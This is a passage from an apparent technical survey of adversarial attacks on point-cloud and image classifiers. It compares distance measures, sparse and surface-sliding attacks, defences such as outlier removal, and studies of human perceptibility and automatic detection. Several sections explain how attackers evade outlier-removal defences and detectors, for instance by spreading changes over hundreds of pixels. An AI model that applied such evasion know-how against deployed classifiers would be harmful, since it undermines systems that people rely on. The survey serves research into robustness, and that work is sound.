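The table uses the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances from the previous section to compare three changes to a flat grid of 32 × 32 points spaced 0.04 apart. In the first, one point moves 0.12 straight off the surface. In the second, one point moves the same distance along the surface, onto another point's position. In the third, every second column slides sideways by 0.02.

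| Change | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Likely appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves 0.12 outward | 0.00016 | 0.12 | A stray dot, three grid spacings off the surface |
| One point moves 0.12 along the surface | 0.00004 | 0 | A small gap in the grid |
| 512 points move 0.02 along the surface | 0.02 | 0.02 | Uneven spacing on a flat surface |

The sliding columns have 128 times the Chamfer distance of the stray dot, although all their points still lie in the same plane. Tightening a limit on this distance would rule out the sliding columns long before the stray dot.

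### A penalty for every moved point

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, give each point a switch $a_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a displacement $e_i$. Point $p_i$ moves to $p_i + a_i e_i$, and the attack minimizes

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i a_i + \lambda_2 D(P, P') + \max(0, \; m(P'))$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the original cloud $P$ and the changed cloud $P'$, and $m$ is the margin, computed from class probabilities. The last term disappears once the attack succeeds, leaving only the number of points and the distance to reduce.

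With Kim and colleagues' settings, $\lambda_1$ = 0.15 and $\lambda_2$ = 50, moving one point fewer counts as much as reducing the distance $D$ by 0.003. The finished clouds had an average Chamfer distance of only 0.00016 on PointNet. If $D$ is the Chamfer distance, it therefore does little to discourage long moves. The researchers found, however, that the Hausdorff distance produced fewer outliers.

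The switches can take any value between 0 and 1 during optimization so that gradients can be used. Each starts at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, chosen at random, and at the end every switch above zero becomes 1. Halving a switch and doubling its displacement gives the same cloud but halves that point's penalty. The optimization can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking a switch without moving its point back, and rounding that switch up to 1 then moves the point farther.

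| Network | Success on ModelNet40 | Points moved, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 59 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.9% | 57 |
| PointASNL | 72.2% | 45 |
| DGCNN | 62.2% | 107 |

On PointNet, an earlier attack that did not penalize moving more points moved 967 points and succeeded on 85.9% of the shapes. About half the points that Kim and colleagues' attack selected were critical points, which supply PointNet's highest feature values. On real scans, starting from the critical points reduced the number of moved points from 37 to 29, but it also lowered the success rate from 90.2% to 88.0% and made the Chamfer distance almost nine times as large.

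### A few points, moved any distance

In *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) fix how many points the attack moves but not how far it moves them. They reason that someone interfering with a laser scanner could realistically change only a few points.

Their gradient attack first moves all the points for a set number of steps and selects the ones that move most. It then returns to the original cloud and, keeping that selection fixed, moves only those points by equal steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. The table shows results on PointNet.

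| Points moved | Success on ModelNet40 | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 1.68 |
| 10 | 61.7% | 2.13 |
| 100 | 93.8% | 3.42 |
| 150 | 97.4% | 5.29 |
| 1,003 (ordinary gradient attack) | 95.8% | 8.18 |

In the first row, a single point moved an average of 1.68 units. Researchers usually scale these shapes to one or two units across, so the point probably ended up well away from the object. Moving a random point about as far succeeded 12.0% of the time, so the size of the move accounts for part of the attack's success.

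The lack of a distance limit probably also explains why Nudge needed so few points on DGCNN. It succeeded on 90.0% of the shapes with 10 points. Kim and colleagues' attack, which penalizes distance, moved 107 points and succeeded on 62.2%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which needs only the class probabilities. It keeps 100 candidate changes and repeatedly combines the best. With one point on DGCNN, it succeeded on 66.3% of the shapes, compared with 36.5% for the gradient attack, so the gradient attack missed many single moves that would have worked. With 150 points on PointNet, the gradient attack succeeded more often, on 97.4% of the shapes compared with 89.1% for the evolutionary search.

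### Choosing points that work together

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, look for points whose moves reinforce each other. Their attack, SCP, takes the 256 points with the largest gradients and builds a set from them one point at a time. It uses the second derivatives of the attack loss, which show how moving one point changes the gradient at that point and at others. Let $A$ hold these derivatives for the points already in the set, $C$ for the candidate, and $B$ for the interactions between them. The candidate joins the set if every eigenvalue of

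$$C - B^\top A^{-1} B$$

is positive, apart from a tiny tolerance. SCP then optimizes the moves of the selected points with a penalty on distance.

Points can pass this test without reinforcing each other. A candidate that doesn't interact with the set has $B = 0$ and passes whenever $C$ has positive eigenvalues. When $A$ itself passes the test, interactions can only lower the eigenvalues, because the subtracted term is never negative. If anything, points that interact less are more likely to pass.

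SCP succeeded on every ModelNet40 shape against PointNet, DGCNN and the newer Point Transformer and Mamba3D, moving 34 to 62 points on average. In the same comparison, Kim and colleagues' attack succeeded on 55% to 89% of shapes. However, SCP ran for ten rounds of 500 steps, while theirs kept its original settings, with 250 iterations. Tang and colleagues did not run the same optimization on the points with the largest gradients alone, so the longer search may explain much of the improvement.

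Their test of different set sizes is more informative about how to divide a budget. These results are for PointNet.

| Points moved | Success | L2 length | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.449 | 0.0606 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.0268 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.443 | 0.0192 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.476 | 0.0091 |
| about 30 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.0032 |

From the first row to the last, the L2 length grew by only 16%, while the Hausdorff distance fell by a factor of 19. The smallest set did better on other measures. The change in curvature, for example, was almost four times as large with about 30 points as with two. Tang and colleagues judged how noticeable the changes were using only such measures, without asking people.

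### Keeping the surface smooth

Wen and colleagues' attack, GeoA³, can move every point but penalizes changes to the shape. The penalty combines the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and a measure of local curvature. To measure curvature at a point, the attack averages the absolute cosines of the angles between the surface normal (the line perpendicular to the surface) and the directions to the point's nearest neighbours.

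On the flat grid, this average is 0. If one point rises by 0.03, each of its four nearest neighbours is 0.05 away, and the average becomes 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. If the point slides along the surface instead, the average stays at 0. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the new curvature and the original, so it mainly discourages outward moves that neighbouring points do not share.

To test how visible the changes were, Wen and colleagues showed people an original point cloud and two attacked versions, one from GeoA³ and one from an earlier attack that limits each point's displacement. In 1,500 comparisons, 128 people judged GeoA³'s version closer to the original 82% of the time. GeoA³'s changes were therefore less noticeable than the other attack's, though people might still notice them.

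### Sliding along the surface

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) removes the outward part of each move. Its attack, SI-Adv, estimates the surface's tangent plane at each point and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in that plane. The length of that part is the point's importance score. Suppose one point has the gradient (3, 0, 4) and another has (4, 0, 0), where the third coordinate is perpendicular to the surface. The first point has the longer full gradient (5 against 4), but the second has the higher importance score (4 against 3).

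The white-box version moves all the points at once. A black-box version tries one point at a time, in an order set by scores from a substitute network. On PAConv, another point-cloud classifier, it averaged 53.9 queries, compared with 73.2 when the order was random.

On a curved surface, a point that moves along the tangent plane leaves the surface. A move of 0.12 on a sphere of radius 0.5 ends 0.014 above it. Across a rounded edge of radius 0.05, the same move ends 0.08 above the surface. Taking ten steps of 0.012 and finding a new plane each time reduces the 0.08 to about 0.013. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend smaller steps, which take longer.

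Another attack, HiT-ADV, puts its changes where the surface is complex and its curvature varies sharply, according to *PWAVEP* (2026). Luo and colleagues' image attack similarly favours busy areas over uniform ones.

### How defences change the best division

Outlier removal works best against attacks that concentrate their displacement on a few points. In the earlier SOR example, a single point can rise just over 0.03 before the defence removes it. An attacker with a total displacement of 0.3 would have to spread it over about ten points, much as a per-point cap would require. Neighbouring points that rise together, like those in L3A's clusters, can move further before being removed.

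Wen and colleagues found that removing the most isolated 1% of points, about ten per cloud, cut the earlier attack's success rate from 100% to 1.4%. GeoA³ still succeeded 83.5% of the time, but this dropped to 24.5% without its Hausdorff penalty and to 53.9% without its curvature penalty. When SOR removed 10% of the points, the full GeoA³ attack's success rate fell to 31.6%.

DUP-Net, a defence by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), follows SOR with a network that adds points to fill out the surface. Huang and colleagues compared four attacks against these defences on PointNet. In the table, 3d-Adv is the earlier attack from Wen and colleagues' tests, and AdvPC is designed to work on several networks.

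| Attack | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3d-Adv | 99.9% | 12.0% | 12.3% | 94.8% |
| AdvPC | 99.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% | 78.6% |
| GeoA³ | 100% | 69.6% | 73.7% | 99.6% |
| SI-Adv | 99.8% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 90.0% |

Sliding points along the surface worked best against both defences that remove outliers, but GeoA³ did better against adversarial training.

Surface reconstruction can undo sliding too. *IF-Defense* (2020) moves the points of an attacked cloud towards a reconstructed surface to counter outward moves, and spaces them evenly to counter crowding along the surface.

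Wen and colleagues designed a second attack to survive resampling. It keeps only the inward or outward part of each point's move, which SI-Adv discards, and encourages even spacing so that the surface bends. After they reconstructed the surface and sampled new points from it, the attack still succeeded on only 19.7% of the shapes on PointNet, 11.2% on PointNet++ and 8.2% on DGCNN.

Bending a surface smoothly requires moving many points, which conflicts with a strict limit on how many can move. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested their attacks against outlier removal. Zhao and colleagues tested Nudge against a simple defence that removes the points furthest from the centre of the cloud. On ModelNet10, a smaller collection, the defence reduced Nudge's success on PointNet from 37.7% to about 20% when the attack moved 10 points, and from 82.3% to about 70% when it moved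 150.

An attacker who knows the defence can also include it in the optimization. DUP-Net's upsampling network is differentiable, and *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reports a 100% success rate for an attack that takes the whole defence into account.

### Attacks and defences from 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks deform whole parts of a shape instead of choosing separate points. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) uses a cage around the object, and *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) uses the medial axis, a kind of skeleton inside the shape. The second paper tests clouds made on DGCNN against four other classifiers, including Point Transformer and Mamba3D, and against the defenses SOR, DUP-Net and IF-Defense. It caps each coordinate's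 change at 0.18 or 0.45, which are both large, but does not limit the total change across all points.

*Topo-ADV* (2026) bases its changes on topology, meaning features such as loops and holes. On noisy real-world point clouds, it succeeded on every shape against both PointNet and DGCNN, but the Chamfer distance was 0.0396 on DGCNN, compared with 0.0037 on PointNet. It also scored well on how evenly the points were spaced, but that is weak evidence of whether people would notice that the surface had bent.

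The defence *APC* (2026) moves every point by a learned offset to counter the attack, whether or not the point stands out. It trains on several types of attack and reports that it also protects against types it has not seen. *3D-ANC* (2025) argues that defences which clean the input or use adversarial training generally fail against unseen types. An attacker facing one of those defences could therefore benefit from dividing the movement among the points in a way that the defence's training did not cover.

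## Concentration and visible distortion

Darkening one pixel by 20 brightness levels uses the same amount of the perturbation budget wherever the pixel is. The change leaves a visible speck in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour, but few people would notice it in grass, where neighbouring pixels often differ by more than 20 levels.

The distance that a budget limits can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people can hardly see although it produces a large distance under the usual norms.

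### Steering changes towards busy areas

Luo and colleagues' attack, described earlier, penalizes changes in uniform areas. Croce and Hein set a firm limit for each pixel instead. In a greyscale image, their local-variation map allows pixel $i$ to change by at most

$$|\delta_i| \le \kappa \sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\min(s_i^{\text{hor}}, \; s_i^{\text{ver}})}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{hor}}$ is the standard deviation of brightness over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, $s_i^{\text{ver}}$ is the same for the pixels above and below, and $\kappa$ sets the overall strength. The table shows three pixels with $\kappa$ = 0.5.

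| Pixel | Left, centre, right | Above, centre, below | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 |
| Edge of a wall | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.14 |

Taking the smaller of the two deviations protects straight edges. A wall pixel at an edge has a very different neighbour on one side, but changing it would leave a speck that breaks the clean line, so the map prevents that change. In colour images, the map scales a pixel's colour values up or down, which mostly changes its brightness rather than its colour.

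The attack needs many more pixels under these limits. In one photograph that Croce and Hein show, an unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and left clearly visible dots. The attack with the map changed 2.7%, and they describe the result as imperceptible.

The map also makes the attack fail more often. Croce and Hein report success rates of 50% to 70% on ordinary networks. When Dong and colleagues ran PGD₀ on ImageNet, adding the map reduced its success rate from 78.8% to 48.1% with 100 pixels and from 92.6% to 61.9% with 200 pixels. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class with 4,000 pixels, the success rate fell from 93.1% to 25.5%.

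Dong and colleagues object that this map depends only on a pixel's immediate neighbours, not on what the image shows. GreedyFool uses a learned distortion map, in which a generator network gives every pixel a visibility between 0 and 1. During training, the program adds random noise of up to 8 brightness levels to a photograph, with less noise where the visibility is high. A second network learns to tell the noisy photographs from the originals, and the generator learns to place the noise where the second network fails to detect it. A small penalty on the visibility values stops the generator from marking every pixel as highly visible, which would leave the photograph unchanged.

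GreedyFool then multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight. The weight is 1 for the 25% of pixels with the lowest visibility and 0 for the 30% with the highest, and it falls linearly in between. If the first group ends at a visibility of 0.2 and the second starts at 0.6, a pixel with a visibility of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, so a gradient of 4 counts as 1. The attack therefore skips some influential pixels and changes less influential ones where the changes are harder to see.

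With a cap of 10 brightness levels, the median number of pixels changed by the complete attack was 38% higher with the map, but a network trained to recognize attacked images was right only 67.9% of the time, down from 75.4% without the map. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dong and colleagues consider hiding changes from people the easier problem and measured only automatic detection. Their results therefore support using the map to evade a detector, but provide little evidence about what people would notice.

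### Three measures of concentration

A per-point cap also limits visible specks, and it doesn't require a map of the image. Shirian and colleagues use three measures to describe how a cap affects a perturbation. Peak change is the largest change to any single value. Top-mass share is the fraction of the L1 total that falls on the most changed values, such as the top 1%. Effective support, which the first section defined as the squared L1 total divided by the squared L2 length, estimates how many values the change is spread across.

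If $k$ values change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, the effective support is exactly $k$. The table compares four perturbations of four pixels, each with an L1 total of 0.7. The top-mass share is the share belonging to the most changed pixel.

| Sizes of the changes | Peak change | Top-mass share | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 57% | 0.49 / 0.25 = 1.96 |
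| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 57% | 0.49 / 0.19 = 2.58 |
| 0.175, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175 | 0.175 | 25% | 4 |

The second and third perturbations have the same peak and the same top-mass share, so only the effective support distinguishes them. Other measures can also fail to distinguish perturbations. Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped L1-APGD at equal totals on CIFAR-10, and found that the top 1% of values accounted for 48% of the change with the cap and 73% without it. The top 5% accounted for almost all of the change in both cases, so the top-5% share could not distinguish them.

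All three measures ignore position. Moving a perturbation from the grass to the sky changes none of them.

### What LPIPS and DISTS compare

LPIPS and DISTS come closer to measuring appearance, because a change's effect on the score depends on the surrounding pixels. LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet. At several layers, it subtracts one image's features from the other's, squares and weights the differences, and averages them over all positions. Researchers fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two altered images looked closer to an original. Identical images have an LPIPS of 0.

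DISTS also compares network features, but in two parts. The first compares each feature's average strength over the whole image, which reflects texture. The second compares how the features vary from place to place, which reflects structure. Replacing a patch of grass with a different patch of similar grass should therefore affect DISTS less than LPIPS.

Both measures depend on a neural network, and adversarial perturbations disturb neural networks more than they disturb people. Part of a high LPIPS value could therefore come from the attack's effect on the network's features, even if people see little difference.

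### What people noticed

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any norm predicts when people first notice a change. They recruited 68 people online and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed attention checks. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have about the same size under that norm.

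One change to the panda image followed the sign of the gradient and affected the whole image, while another affected 96 scattered pixels. At the point where people noticed each change, the median L1 total was about 120 times as large for the whole-image change as for the scattered one. The whole-image change had by then moved each colour value by an average of about 4 levels, and the scattered change had moved the colour values in its 96 pixels by an average of 31.

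L-infinity also failed to track what people could see. In the cat image, people noticed a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels at a median of 35 levels, but they noticed a change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of only 12 levels. An L-infinity cap low enough to hide a change to a small patch may therefore be too high to hide a change to a large one.

A comparison by Sen and colleagues shows that no norm reliably measures how visible a change is. They changed 288 red values on the cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. Both versions changed the same number of values by the same amount, so at any given strength every norm gives them the same size. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 levels, but noticed the change around the eyes at 37.

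Maps based on local variation don't account for where people look. Such a map would probably allow changes around an animal's eyes because that area has plenty of detail, even though people look at eyes closely.

The L3 norm matched the participants' answers better than the other measures tested, which included SSIM and a distance between network features, but none matched them well. The study used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original to compare, which viewers of an attacked image usually can't do.

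*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) found a similar mismatch with a different task. Twenty people saw an original image with up to 20 altered versions and chose the five that looked closest to it. Their choices agreed well with one another but differed from a ranking by L1 distance.

LPIPS did much better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), where its value, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how easily people noticed different attacks. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked people's answers better than L2 did. However, the correlation compares whole types of attack, and a measure can rank those correctly but still be inaccurate for individual images. The attacks in the study included L2 and L-infinity attacks, JPEG compression distortions, small spatial warps and colour shifts. None of these concentrates its change on a few pixels, so it is uncertain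 how well LPIPS reflects the visibility of isolated dots.

### Lowering the cap under a fixed budget

In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues measured how much L1 attacks depend on large individual changes. They ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on six ordinary networks, with an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. They ran each attack first with no cap on individual changes, then with six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they chose the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. The table gives that cap and the success rates without and with it.

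| Dataset and network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 (96.0%, 92.7%) | 32/255 (90.8%, 88.6%) | 16/255 (96.0%, 92.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 8/255 (96.9%, 93.0%) | 32/255 (89.3%, 88.1%) | 16/255 (96.4%, 95.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 (97.5%, 93.9%) | 32/255 (93.3%, 91.8%) | 8/255 (96.2%, 92.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 2/255 (97.4%, 98.3%) | 8/255 (91.4%, 87.3%) | 2/255 (92.2%, 89.9%) |
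| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 (89.0%, 85.0%) | 8/255 (86.3%, 83.4%) | 8/255 (89.7%, 88.8%) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 (63.5%, 67.3%) | 8/255 (71.1%, 68.3%) | 16/255 (76.0%, 74.0%) |

No combination needed a cap above 32/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled.

The 97% is partly a product of the selection rule, which excludes anything below 95%. The lowest workable caps are more informative, though they also depend somewhat on the rule. The median cap is 8/255 if the attack has to keep 90% or 95% of its success, but 32/255 if it has to keep 99%.

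The comparison may also favour the caps slightly for SLIDE and FMN. The capped runs used exact joint projection, which strengthened most attacks in Croce and Hein's tests, while the uncapped runs kept each attack's original method.

The linear calculation suggests why caps weaken attacks so little. A cap forces the attacker to move budget from the most influential values to the next most influential, so its effect depends on how much smaller the gradients of those next values are. In the earlier four-point example, with a budget of 2, a cap of 1 reduced the gain only from 8 to 7. A real image has thousands of values, and many of them probably have gradients not far below the largest. Even at a cap of 4/255, an attacker can use the whole ImageNet budget by changing 1,275 colour values, less than 1% of those in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

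A larger budget tended to allow tighter caps. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the L1 budget, the chosen cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other 8.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the caps also reduced LPIPS and DISTS. For L1-APGD, a cap of 4/255 lowered median LPIPS by 68%, from 0.0155 to 0.0049, and median DISTS by 62%. At a cap of 8/255, median LPIPS fell by 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE. Shirian and colleagues report lower measured distances but do not claim that people would find the images harder to tell apart.

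The concentration measures predicted these distances only weakly. Across 5,835 successful attacks, peak change had a rank correlation of 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS. Effective support had correlations of 0.13 and 0.08, so perturbations spread over more values scored as slightly more distorted, if anything. These figures combine attacks with different totals, and a perturbation with a larger total may both reach more values and distort the image more.

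### Clipping afterwards compared with searching under the cap

An attacker could instead run an ordinary attack and then clip any change that exceeds the cap. Shirian and colleagues tested this on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255. The clipped L1-APGD perturbations succeeded on 46.7% of the images and the clipped FMN perturbations on 3.8%. When the attacks applied the cap throughout the search, both succeeded on about 92%.

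The difference arises because clipping frees part of the budget and leaves it unused. In the four-pixel example from the first section, the margin starts at 0.45 and the attack (+0.7, 0, 0, 0) lowers it to −0.25. Clipping the change at a cap of 0.4 raises the margin to 0.05, and the attack fails. Using the freed 0.3 to darken the third pixel lowers the margin by another 0.15, to −0.10, so the attack succeeds within the cap.

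Clipping probably weakens FMN more because FMN is a minimum-norm attack. Its perturbations barely move the input past the point where the classifier changes its answer, so removing almost any part undoes the attack. L1-APGD, a fixed-budget attack, often moves the input further past that point. The 88-point gap for FMN therefore reflects this small margin as well as the value of reallocation. A capped attack also runs its search from the start, so it may find a completely different perturbation instead of rearranging the old one.

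### Why a tighter cap can seem to help

Any perturbation allowed under a tight cap is also allowed under a looser cap or no cap, so a perfect attack would never succeed more often under the tighter limit. Real attacks sometimes do. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

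A cap can make the search easier by preventing the large changes to single pixels whose effects the gradient predicts badly.

More search narrowed the gap between capped and uncapped attacks in one case. On 700 ImageNet images attacked through ResNet-50, a single run of L1-APGD had a success rate 4.0 percentage points higher with a cap of 64/255 than without one. After five runs with different random seeds, the difference was 2.0 points. The capped attack alone still succeeded on 18 images, and the uncapped attack alone on four.

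Comparing capped attacks with a weak uncapped attack also understates how much the caps reduce success. On ViT-B/16, L1-APGD with a cap of 4/255 reached 106% of its uncapped success but only 85% of its success with a cap of 32/255, its best result. The 4/255 cap would not have met the 95% rule if that best result had been the baseline.

### Adversarially trained networks

Caps had less consistent effects on adversarially trained networks. The table gives the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of an attack's success. "None" means that no tested cap did.

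| Network | Trained against | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | None | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | None | 4/255 |

The results for L1-APGD on L-infinity-trained networks are consistent with how those networks were trained. Training against L-infinity perturbations teaches a network to withstand small changes spread over the whole image, and a tight cap leaves the attacker mostly with changes of that kind. This training doesn't cover large changes to a few pixels, so ruling them out weakens the attack more. Training against L1 perturbations does include concentrated changes, which may explain why a cap of 32/255 weakened L1-APGD only slightly on L1-trained networks.

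SLIDE's result on ImageNet seems to contradict this, but it rests on very few images. Without a cap, SLIDE broke 44 of the 731 correctly classified images, while L1-APGD broke 152. Five percent of SLIDE's 44 is only about two images. Those 44 may also be the easiest images, which almost any division of the budget would break. Success rates on robust networks were generally low at these budgets, so small differences could change the chosen cap a lot.

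### Detecting sparse changes automatically

Concentration also affects whether software can detect an attack. Dong and colleagues tested two detectors on ImageNet. One uses statistics designed to find messages hidden in images, and the other is a network trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. The table compares GreedyFool at four caps with a dense attack that repeatedly follows the sign of the gradient.

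| Attack | Largest change, in brightness levels | Pixels changed | Hidden-message detector | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense sign attack | 1 | 80,372 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| GreedyFool | 255 | 27 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| GreedyFool | 10 | 222.5 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| GreedyFool | 5 | 472 | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| GreedyFool | 2.5 | 1,121 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

The hidden-message detector almost always caught tiny changes spread over most of the image, but it missed many sparse ones. The trained network easily recognized a few extreme pixels but did no better than chance against about a thousand small changes. To avoid both detectors, an attacker would spread the budget over several hundred pixels.

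*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector that is much harder to avoid in this way, at least when it can examine many images together. The detector compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. One statistic measures whether the batch's features are more or less spread out than those of the clean images. Another measures how the features respond when random noise is added to each image. A threshold keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

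On CIFAR-10, the combined test detected almost every batch of images attacked with Sparse-PGD, which changed between 10 and 100 pixels per image, or with L1-APGD at budgets of 10 to 30. The spread statistic alone did nearly as well, detecting 97.7% of batches at an L1 budget of 10. The noise statistic detected only 23%, 48% and 72% of the L1-APGD batches at budgets of 10, 20 and 30. Both statistics use the classifier's features instead of pixel values, so moving the changes from the sky to the grass in an image would not necessarily hide them.

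Detection becomes harder when only some of the images in a batch are attacked. In a separate experiment with dense L-infinity attacks, Zhou and colleagues mixed 10 attacked images with 40 clean ones. The combined test detected 35% of these batches, and the spread statistic detected 78%. Attackers can also optimize against the test. In batches of ten images, this reduced the spread statistic's detection rate from 100% to 19%, although the combined test still detected 82%. An alarm doesn't identify which images are attacked, and a harmless difference between the incoming and the clean images can also trigger it.

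### Reading a curve of success against distortion

Plotting success rate on the vertical axis against distortion on the horizontal axis shows how much more often an attack succeeds as distortion increases. An attack is clearly better than another if its point is higher and further left, meaning it succeeds more often with less distortion. The table gives six such points from Shirian and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

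| Attack | Cap | Success | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | None | 89.4% | 0.0155 | 0.0194 |
| L1-APGD | 4/255 | 85.5% | 0.0049 | 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | None | 86.6% | 0.0098 | 0.0126 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.0073 | 0.0104 |
| FMN | None | 90.1% | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |
| FMN | 8/255 | 88.6% | 0.0025 | 0.0044 |

The slope of a curve plotting attack success against LPIPS shows where a tighter cap stops being worthwhile. Adding a cap of 4/255 to L1-APGD lowered success by 3.9 points and, on images where both versions succeeded, reduced LPIPS by about 0.0105. Tightening the cap to 2/255 lowered success by another 6.8 points but reduced LPIPS by only about 0.002 more.

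The importance-guided attack described earlier raised both success and distortion. When both rise, one result from each attack isn't enough to decide which is better, because the weaker attack might have gained just as much success if it had been allowed the same distortion. Comparing them requires measuring the weaker attack's success across a range of distortion levels.

Unequal totals can make a comparison misleading. In the table, uncapped FMN beats capped L1-APGD on all three measures, but FMN is a minimum-norm attack and may have used a smaller total. The comparison is fair for the finished images, but it doesn't show that FMN divides a given total better. Testing that would require both attacks to use the same L1 total on each image. Shirian and colleagues matched totals this way when they compared peak change and effective support. For LPIPS and DISTS, they gave the capped and uncapped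 runs the same limit but didn't match the totals actually used, so part of the 68% reduction could come from a smaller total.

Comparing attacks on different sets of successful images is also unfair. Suppose five easy images need an LPIPS of 0.002 and five hard ones need 0.010. An attack that succeeds on all ten has a median of 0.006. An attack that makes the same changes to the easy images but fails on the hard ones has a median of 0.002, so its changes seem less visible even though it does no better on any image. Shirian and colleagues checked for this by comparing only images on which both versions had succeeded, and the caps still reduced LPIPS and DISTS for all three attacks.

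That check leaves out the images that only one version could break. A curve can include them by showing the share of all correctly classified images that the attack breaks at or below each level of distortion. In the example, both attacks reach 50% at an LPIPS of 0.002, but only the first reaches 100% at 0.010.

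## Sharing a budget between whole inputs, and training with uneven budgets

A budget can also cover a whole set of inputs, such as photographs. The attacker then decides how much each photograph receives, as well as which pixels to change within it. Standard robustness tests give every input the same limit, so the attacker can't move unused budget from an easy input to a harder one.

Suppose a classifier labels five inputs correctly, and the smallest changes that flip their labels are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. If an attacker splits a total budget of 10 equally, each input gets 2, which is enough to flip only the first two. This wastes 1 unit on the first input and 6 on the three inputs that need more than 2. If the attacker pools the budget instead, they can flip the first three inputs with 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The remaining 4 units are not enough to flip the fourth.

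Attacking the easiest inputs first works best here, because every flipped input counts the same. The table shows the total budget each attacker needs.

| Inputs flipped | Total with equal shares | Total when pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 |

If the classifier already gets some inputs wrong, an equal limit wastes their whole share, while a pooled attacker spends nothing on them.

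### Maximizing the number of successes

Koo, Klabjan and Utke (2020), in *Inverse Classification with Limited Budget and Maximum Number of Perturbed Samples*, made the number of successes the objective. They were mainly interested in helping people rather than attacking classifiers. Inverse classification looks for changes to a person's data that would lead to a better prediction, such as a treatment that moves a patient from "likely to die" to "likely to survive". Because drugs and staff are limited, each feature $i$ has its own total $B_i$, which all the patients share:

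$$\max \sum_j z_j \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j z_j (\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij})^2 \le B_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the method changes input $j$, and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the new value of feature $i$. The probability of the desired class must also exceed that of every other class by at least 0.1.

With several budgets, starting with the input that uses the least in total can reduce the number of inputs that fit. Suppose two features each have a budget of 4. Input A uses 2 of the first budget and 1 of the second, B uses 4 of the first only, and C uses 4 of the second only. A uses the least in total, but choosing it rules out both B and C, which would fit together.

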